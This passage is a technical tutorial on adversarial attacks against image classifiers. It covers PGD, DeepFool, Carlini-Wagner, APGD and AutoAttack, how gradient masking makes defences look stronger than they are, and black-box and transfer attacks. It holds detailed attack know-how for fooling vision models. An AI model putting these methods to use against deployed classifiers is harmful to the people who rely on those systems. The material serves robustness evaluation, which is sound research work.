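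The loss has many local maxima within the budget, so PGD could stop at a poor one depending on where it starts. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were nearly equal, without extreme outliers. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along the gradient could not have found them.

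The next table shows their results for an MNIST network trained on adversarial images, with ε = 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of the original digits correctly.

| Attack | Backward passes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

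Each additional gain takes far more computation than the last. On a CIFAR-10 network trained in the same way, accuracy was 56.1% after one attack step and 45.8% after 20. Iteration matters much more for ordinary networks, as the earlier ResNet-18 results showed.

Because the final losses were similar, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do significantly better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist, and their evidence came from a few networks and one loss, the cross-entropy. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks like theirs, but PGD with this loss fails badly on some others.

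### The nearest decision boundary: DeepFool

In PGD, the attacker chooses a maximum perturbation size in advance, and the attack usually reaches it. To find the smallest perturbation that works, the attacker could repeat PGD with different maximum sizes. DeepFool, an untargeted L2 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead moves the image directly toward the nearest decision boundary.

It treats the network as linear around the current image. For each wrong class k, let h be the correct logit minus the logit of k, and let w be the pixel gradient of h. If the logits really were linear, the boundary between the two classes would be at a distance of h divided by the length of w, and the shortest step to it would be

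−h × w / (squared length of w).

DeepFool computes the distance to the boundary of every wrong class and steps towards the closest one. Because the network is not linear, this step may fall short, so the program linearises again at the new image and repeats until the predicted class changes. Each iteration needs the gradient of every logit, which takes one backward pass per class. This means ten passes on CIFAR-10, and a thousand on ImageNet unless the program considers only the highest-scoring classes.

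In the three-pixel network, the score h is 0.5 and w is (−1, −3, 2), whose squared length is 14, so the step is about (0.036, 0.107, −0.071). It brings the score exactly to zero because neither hidden unit switches off on the way. A real attack goes slightly further so that the answer changes.

Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool produced closer adversarial images than L-BFGS. DeepFool can still overshoot, because it stops at the first adversarial image without checking for a nearer one. Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which also linearises the boundary but favours points close to the original. After crossing the boundary, FAB moves part of the way back and searches again. A targeted version considers only one wrong class at a time, so each iteration takes one backward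 pass and two forward passes.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty form of the L-BFGS attack and changed almost every part of it. Their L2 attack minimises

(squared L2 norm of δ) + c × f(x + δ),

where f(x′) is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, but never less than −κ. With κ = 0, f is positive while another class is ahead and zero once the target has caught up, after which the optimiser only reduces the size of the perturbation. A larger κ demands that the target win by a margin, which gives a more confident wrong answer at the price of a larger change.

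Here c multiplies the loss, so the smallest c that works gives the closest image, and the program finds that value by binary search. In their experiments, the solution found this way was within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases.

They also replaced the limits on the pixel values with a change of variables. Instead of adjusting a pixel directly, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number w, and the pixel value is

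½ × (tanh(w) + 1),

which always lies between 0 and 1. For w = 0 it is 0.5, and for w = 2 it is 0.982. By the chain rule, the program multiplies each pixel's derivative by the slope of this function, which is 0.5 at w = 0 and about 0.035 at w = 2. This lets one use any optimiser. Clipping pixels after every step can confuse an optimiser with momentum, since the image it receives differs from the one it has just computed. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions, where the derivative is zero and a pixel can get stuck.

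The L-infinity version needed another modification because the gradient of the L-infinity norm affects only the pixel value that has changed most. When the optimiser reduces that change, another becomes the largest, and the search can swing back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

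To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 backward passes per image. For each round, 1,000 iterations would usually have been enough to come within 5% of the best result. They estimate that their attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity methods, and about 10 times slower than iterated sign steps.

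It found far smaller perturbations than DeepFool. The average L2 norm for an untargeted attack was 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. For a randomly chosen target on ImageNet, the average was 0.96, or a typical change of about half an 8-bit step per pixel value. These figures are for images rounded to 8 bits. Where rounding undid the misclassification, the program adjusted individual pixels to restore it.

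The advantage under L-infinity was smaller. For a random target on CIFAR-10, their attack needed an average change of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for iterated sign steps. For the easiest target, iterated sign steps needed a smaller change than their attack, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Part of the improvement came from replacing cross-entropy with a difference between logits. The pixel gradient of the cross-entropy is

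−(1 − p) × (gradient of the correct logit) + the sum, over the wrong classes, of (probability of the class) × (gradient of its logit),

where p is the probability of the correct class. When the model is very confident, 1 − p and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. The difference between two logits has no such factors, and its gradient keeps a useful size.

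A sign step ignores the gradient's magnitude, so a small gradient need not hurt it. But the step fails when the gradient is too small for the computer to represent. Suppose a model's logits for an image are 2, 1 and 0, and we multiply all its logits by 1,000. The model's predicted class for each image stays the same, but its probabilities for the wrong classes in this example fall below 10⁻⁴³⁰, while the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The program rounds these probabilities to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and its sign gives no direction.

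In an attack that balances loss against perturbation size, a very small gradient causes problems even if it isn't zero. Carlini and Wagner measured an average cross-entropy gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial image. The weight on the loss, c, must therefore be very large for the optimiser to move away from the original image. After the first few steps, this large c makes the loss far more important than the perturbation's size, and the optimiser overshoots.

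Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives on MNIST. For an average target class, cross-entropy gave perturbations with a mean norm of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit difference. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but it succeeded on every image, while three other objectives based on probabilities failed on about half.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found much larger effects on networks that other researchers had built to resist attacks. One CIFAR-10 network appeared to keep an accuracy of 79.67% when the attack used cross-entropy, but its accuracy was 41.16% when the attack used a targeted loss based on logits. The cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the cross-entropy attack much more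 effective.

Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is unaffected by such rescaling:

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

When the first class is correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −1/2 both for logits of 2, 1 and 0 and for logits of 2,000, 1,000 and 0. It is positive only when the model gives a wrong answer. Across networks, the plain logit difference was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

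### An adaptive step size

PGD also requires choosing a step size. If the steps are too large, the search jumps around a maximum without reaching it, and if they are too small, it stays close to its starting point. Croce and Hein found that the loss soon stopped rising with almost any fixed step, so running the attack for longer helped little.

Their Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts the step as it goes. It starts with a step of 2ε, which under L-infinity can take a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At a series of checkpoints, the program halves the step if either

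- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- the best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, it continues from the best image it has found. For a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It therefore searches a wide area during the long early periods and refines the result during the shorter later ones. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. The user has to choose only the number of iterations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass.

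On 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, APGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, and the best version of PGD with a fixed step reduced it to 54.84%. With the DLR loss, the averages were 48.53% and 50.47%. Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step size did.

### AutoAttack

Before 2020, the researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attack, its loss, its step size and its number of iterations. A poor choice made the defence look better, and nobody could easily compare two papers. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a single test, AutoAttack:

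- APGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 iterations;
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, for one run against each of nine wrong classes;
- targeted FAB, also against nine classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes to square patches of the image, with up to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient attacks take up to 1,900 backward passes per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

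The attacks are deliberately different, because each can fail on a model that another breaks. The table shows the accuracy of four networks from Croce and Hein's tests under each attack. Two of the networks are from Mądry and colleagues, one is a defence by Pang and colleagues, and one is a defence by Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
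|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On Pang and colleagues' network, the cross-entropy attack barely worked, while both logit-based attacks reduced accuracy to zero. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB failed completely and the gradient-free attack did best. Accuracy on that network is lower under the combined attacks than under any single one because different attacks succeeded on different images.

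The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks was only about one point lower on MNIST and three points lower on CIFAR-10 than in earlier evaluations. This supports their conjecture about PGD for networks of this kind, especially since the best single attack on MNIST used no gradients.

AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than reported. The original evaluation of that network had used 180 starts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 backward passes.

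Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. The accuracy it measures is an upper limit on the model's true accuracy under attack, since someone may find an adversarial image where all four methods failed.

### Later work on evaluation

AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks networks by accuracy under attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says it is widely considered the most reliable test so far.

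Programs can still differ when their settings are fixed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any of the attacks had found. No attack scored 100%, which would have required matching the smallest known perturbation for every image.

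Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the two versions of APGD scored about 97.5%, iterated sign steps 94.6% and the single sign step 62.9%. Nearly all the best attacks normalised the gradient, so that the length of a step didn't depend on the gradient's size, and those that ranked first all varied their step size. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack scored only 62.5% in its weakest implementations, but it was designed to run for many thousands of iterations and the limit of 2,000 passes put it at a disadvantage.

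Implementation details had large effects. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% under L-infinity, while another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy loss by default and the other library used DLR. More random starts can also lower the score when computation is limited. In a third library, five random starts instead of one used up the allowed passes early, and APGD's L1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to about 26%.

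Several recent papers have tried to reduce the computation needed for evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images, runs 40 iterations instead of 100, and omits FAB, which had been ineffective against the models in question. The first two changes cut the gradient computation to about a tenth. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. That error is small enough for comparing models that differ by several points, but too large for ranking models with similar accuracies.

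*Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated framework that runs quick checks before the main attacks. One check compares white-box and black-box results and treats a difference above 0.15 as a warning that the gradients may be unreliable. The framework also tests several norms, since a network that resists small L-infinity changes may still be vulnerable to L1 or L2 changes.

A stronger attack can be less informative when testing models that were never designed to resist one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many properties of image classifiers, combines the fast gradient sign method with PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly all ordinary models to below 10% accuracy. Such low scores can be accurate and still leave little difference between the models to measure. The paper also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image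 resolution.

### One perturbation for many images

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on many pictures, including ones the attacker has not seen. The attacker collects sample images x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N and chooses δ to

maximise the average of loss(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with δ within the budget.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the program computes the pixel gradient for every sample image with the current δ added, averages the results, updates δ and projects it back into the budget. This takes one backward pass per sample image. In the computational graph, δ is a single node that all the altered images use, so backpropagation automatically adds their contributions to the gradient of δ.

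In the three-pixel network, the images (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) both belong to class A. The first has the pixel gradient (−1, −3, 2). For the second, the second hidden unit is off and the gradient is (1, −2, 1). The average gradient is (0, −2.5, 1.5), so the shared sign step leaves the first pixel unchanged, brightens the second and darkens the third. With a budget of 0.1, this step lowers the two scores by 0.5 and 0.3, while separate steps would lower them by 0.6 and 0.4. The shared perturbation is weaker, but once the attacker has found it, they can apply it to another picture without computing any gradients.

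The attacker also uses the pixel gradient to make an adversarial patch, but may change only a small region of the image, where each pixel can take any valid value. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 picture and is easy to see, so it does not meet the narrow definition of an adversarial image. To make the patch work wherever it appears, the program pastes it into many pictures at random positions, often with random sizes and angles, and averages the gradient over all of them. The derivative for one pixel of the patch is the sum of the derivatives at the places where that pixel lands. With 20 pictures and 10 positions in each, one update takes 200 backward passes.

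Averaging also helps against a classifier with a random component, whose gradient at a given image varies from run to run. For such models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at the same image before each APGD step. Their attacks again produced lower accuracies than the original papers had reported in all nine cases tested.

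## When the gradient misleads or cannot be computed

An attack based on the pixel gradient can fail because the gradient gives no useful direction, or because the attacker lacks the weights needed to compute it. Neither failure shows that a model is safe, since adversarial images may still exist close to the original. An attacker can often find them by correcting the gradient, estimating it from the model's outputs, or computing it on another model.

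### Defensive distillation

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial images, even though such images exist nearby. One cause is a saturated softmax, as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 1,000. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, produced this effect by accident.

The method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before the exponential. It trains a first network at a high temperature and records that network's probabilities for the training images. It then trains a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, at the same temperature, and uses this second network at temperature 1.

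During training, the second network has to produce probabilities near 0 and 1 despite the division by T, so its logits become about T times as large. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. Without the division, these large logits saturate the softmax, and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero for most images.

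On MNIST, the defence reduced the success rate of one existing attack from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use differences between logits, succeeded on every image, and the average size of the perturbation did not depend on the temperature (correlation −0.05). Dividing the logits by T again before the softmax was enough to make the older L-BFGS attack work. The same change did not help the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

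They concluded that distillation had added almost no value. For a random target class, the mean L2 norm rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 norm nearly doubled, but 0.60 still amounts to a typical change of less than three 8-bit steps per pixel value.

### A stand-in for the derivative

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The proposers had argued, without a mathematical guarantee, that each defence withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Using corrected gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

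Several of these defences contained a step without a useful derivative. Suppose someone protects the three-pixel network by rounding each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The derivative of the rounding function is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The backward pass multiplies each pixel's adjoint by this derivative, which gives a pixel gradient of (0, 0, 0).

Athalye and colleagues' correction, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, keeps the real step in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a similar, smooth function in the backward pass. If the defence is g and the classifier is f, the chain rule multiplies the gradient of f at g(x) by the derivatives of g. Rounding changes a value only slightly, so g(x) is close to x, and the identity function, with slope 1, can stand in for it:

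gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x).

For the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), this gives (−1, −3, 2), the same gradient as without the defence. The sign step of 0.1 then produces (0.6, 0.3, 0.7), which rounding leaves unchanged, and the answer switches to class B. Rounding protects this image against any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.05. But raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so rounding magnifies some small changes and erases others.

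The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp in the backward pass. When they also used a stand-in for the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another, probably because it was then optimising the image for a different model. Using a stand-in only in the backward pass still makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

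Long loops cause a related problem, because backpropagating through them multiplies together a long series of derivatives. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰ and a hundred factors of 2 give about 10³⁰, and neither is usable. PixelDefend has such a loop, which uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues again used the identity as the stand-in. For other loops they suggest a change of variables, in which the attacker optimises a vector z and computes the image as h(z). If h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, the attacker can leave the loop out of the gradient computation.

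### Averaging over randomness

Other defences randomly change the image or the network on each run. An attacker maximises the average loss to find a perturbation that works for most of the random choices. As with a universal perturbation, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws the random choices several times, runs a backward pass for each draw and averages the resulting gradients. Athalye and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation.

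The number of draws matters because a single gradient can be mostly noise. Suppose the derivative for one pixel follows a bell curve across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign is wrong about 2% of the time.

One of the ICLR defences randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its proposers had called an attack on all the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0% by averaging gradients over those choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

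The table shows four of the seven defences with masked gradients. The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so only the two accuracies in the same row are comparable.

| Defence | Source of the problem | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy with corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | jumps | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression, ImageNet | steps without a derivative, some of them random | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
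| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | long loop | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which rebuilds each MNIST digit with a generative network before classifying it. They found adversarial digits that the generative network could produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged, and the classifier would still get them wrong. The real version rebuilds images imperfectly, which also disturbed the perturbations, and the attack worked on only 45% of digits.

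The two defences without masked gradients both trained the network on adversarial images, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower either one's accuracy below the reported figure. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy to 80%. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the combination using corrected gradients, its accuracy was only 30%, lower than the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone.

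### Masking in an ordinary network

A network can mask its gradients even if every step has a correct derivative. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small convolutional network with a skip connection in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end, on adversarial images, for at most one pass through the data and with very small weight updates. The front end changed the image very little.

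A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with this front end classified 91% of clean images correctly and kept 88% accuracy under PGD. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack reduced accuracy only to 75%. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, reduced it to 1%, and PGD with the front end's derivative replaced by the identity reduced it to 0%. Backpropagation had computed the derivatives correctly, but they described the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of each image and were a poor guide to its behaviour in the rest of the perturbation budget.

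Boytsov and colleagues also built a classifier that chose one of three such models at random for each query. When the underlying networks had been trained on weak adversarial images, the classifier was 90.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 under an extended version of AutoAttack with averaged gradients and Square Attack. Adversarial images made using the networks without their front ends reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate a model's accuracy under attack by more than 70 percentage points, despite the variety of its attacks.

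### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.
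- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

Each result conflicts with what a working attack should achieve. An attacker with an unlimited L-infinity budget can replace the picture with one of another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, reports that a ResNet-20 still had 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had shown another of the signs, with 80% accuracy under its proposers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made on a different network.

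Boytsov and colleagues' models also showed some of these signs. For comparison, the team tested adversarially trained networks without a front end, where true gradients gave the stronger attack, as they usually do. PGD with true gradients reduced one ResNet-18's accuracy to 42%, compared with 53% for PGD with gradients estimated from queries.

A model can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, especially for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case. Evaluators therefore also design an adaptive attack, which is built for the particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

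### A defence from 2024

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, describes a classifier that receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It makes a prediction from each of several layers and combines the predictions using CrossMax. This method subtracts the highest score within each layer from that layer's scores, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class across layers, and finally takes one of the upper scores for each class (the third highest in the released code). As evidence of robustness, the paper shows that attacks on the model produce recognisable features of the target class, as they often do with robust models.

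Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Holding the defence's random choices constant made it much smoother. They also tested the original attack by retraining the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial image nearby, then running the attack again. It succeeded only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claimed accuracy.

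They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy of the model with CrossMax replaced by a plain average | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more draws, more steps and a logit-based loss | 11.3% |

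On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.8%. The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from differentiating a slightly different model and using the resulting images against the real one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognisable perturbations do not prove that a model is robust, even though robust models often have them.

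The first version of this evaluation also had an error. It measured each stage's perturbation from the output of the previous stage, so the total could exceed the limit. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit, and says that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks within the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error, and they recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program to prevent such errors. The figures above are from the corrected version. The 11% accuracy is better than the near-zero accuracy of an ordinary network, but far below 62%.

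### Estimating the gradient from queries

Finite differences are slow, but they become useful in the black-box setting because they need only the model's outputs. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Inception v3, whose input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Estimating one gradient takes two queries per value, or 536,406 in total. At 10 milliseconds per query, this would take about an hour and a half, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients.

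ZOO (zeroth order optimization) therefore estimates the derivatives for only a small batch of pixel values at a time, changes those values and moves on to the next batch, choosing important pixels first. This saves work, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that targeted attacks estimating the gradient value by value still need on the order of millions of queries for an ImageNet classifier.

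Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the pixels at once, in random directions. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws vectors u₁, …, uₙ of bell-curve noise and estimates the gradient of an output F as

the average, over all i, of uᵢ × (F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ,

where σ is a small number. The fraction is the slope of F in the direction uᵢ, or approximately g·uᵢ. The estimate adds up the directions, each weighted by its slope, and on average this gives g.

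The three-pixel network shows why. Its gradient at (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) is (−1, −3, 2), and for simplicity we can use directions made of 1s and −1s:

| Direction u | Slope g·u | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −2 | (−2, −2, −2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −6 | (−6, −6, 6) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | (4, −4, 4) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The average of the last column is exactly (−1, −3, 2). An estimate from only one of these directions could be far off or even zero.

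Each pair of queries measures the slope in only one direction, but the gradient has d unknown entries, one for each pixel value. With n random directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)). For Inception v3, 100 directions give a cosine of about 0.02, and a cosine of 0.5 requires about 89,000 directions, or 179,000 queries. The number of queries needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to the number of pixel values.

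An attack does not need an accurate estimate, however. A cosine of 0.02 is about ten times that of a typical random direction, and the attack can use many small steps. Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception v3 with random target classes and an L-infinity budget of 0.05:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Only the top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
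| Only the top class | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first figure is about a forty-sixth of the number of queries that finite differences need for a single gradient. If the attacker can see only the top class, a small change to the image usually leaves the label the same, so there is no slope to measure. The attacker starts from a picture of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original. To get a score that varies smoothly, the attacker adds random noise to many copies of the current image and counts how many keep the target label, which takes many queries per estimate.

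Queries can also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-recognition service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries would cost about $22, and 2.7 million about $6,500.

### Searching fewer dimensions

An attacker can reduce the number of queries by restricting the form of the perturbation. A 32 by 32 colour pattern enlarged to the size of the image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, so finite differences take 6,144 queries instead of 536,406. The restriction helps only if such patterns contain more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same dimension would. In a random subspace, the estimate would be more accurate, but the attacker would lose more by ignoring the other directions than they gained in accuracy.

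For ImageNet, Boytsov and colleagues divided the image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and randomly grouped them in fives. A 224 by 224 image has 784 squares, or about 157 groups. If the three colours in a group change together, one gradient estimate takes about 314 queries. But derivatives of opposite sign within a group cancel. Ten steps of this attack left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 23% accuracy and a vision transformer with 60%, while PGD with true gradients reduced both to zero. PGD also had more steps and more starting points, so grouping accounts for only part of the difference.

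### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate a gradient. It picks a square patch at a random position, proposes a new perturbation there and keeps it if it improves the attack's loss. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule and that the attack uses the full perturbation budget at every step. Under L-infinity, the changed values therefore move straight to the edge of their allowed range.

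In untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier L-infinity method. We can't compare this directly with the NES figures, which are for targeted attacks. Gradient masking doesn't affect Square Attack, which only compares losses, but randomness in the model can make these comparisons unreliable. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three ordinary ResNet-18 networks in a random ensemble, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76% under Square Attack, compared with 1% for a single network. PGD with true gradients still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2%.

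### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker can also train or download a substitute, compute gradients on it and submit the finished image to the real model. This may need no queries at all, but the gradient is now that of a different function. A step of L2 length ε along the substitute's gradient changes the real model's output by about

ε × (length of the real model's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

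The pixel gradient is the most efficient direction only for the model that the attacker differentiates. If its cosine with the gradient of the model under attack is 0.1, a small step along it has a tenth of the effect of an equally long step along that model's gradient. For an image of 150,528 values, this is still about 39 times the effect of a step in a typical random direction.

In their original study, Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by making adversarial images of MNIST training digits using one model and testing them on others. The table shows the error rates for four of their models: a linear classifier, two networks with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input).

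| Made on | Linear | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| 100-100 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| 200-200 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |

Most adversarial images made on one model did not fool another, but they caused more errors than larger random noise did. The success rate also depended on the direction of transfer: 38.2% of images made on the 200-200 network fooled the linear classifier, but only 3.9% of those made on the linear classifier fooled the 200-200 network.

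These perturbations were close to the smallest that fooled the original model, which left little margin for differences between models. Szegedy and colleagues also trained two networks of the same shape on separate halves of the dataset. Perturbations made on one gave an error rate of 5.9% on the other, compared with about 2% on clean digits. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the same size gave only 2.7%.

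Carlini and Wagner obtained the margin by raising the constant κ in their loss, which requires a more confident wrong answer. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, transfer success rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at κ = 20. Transfer to a defensively distilled network also reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. An attacker could therefore have broken that defence without differentiating the distilled network. Targeted transfer is harder because the second model has to give the same wrong label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to estimate gradients from queries instead.

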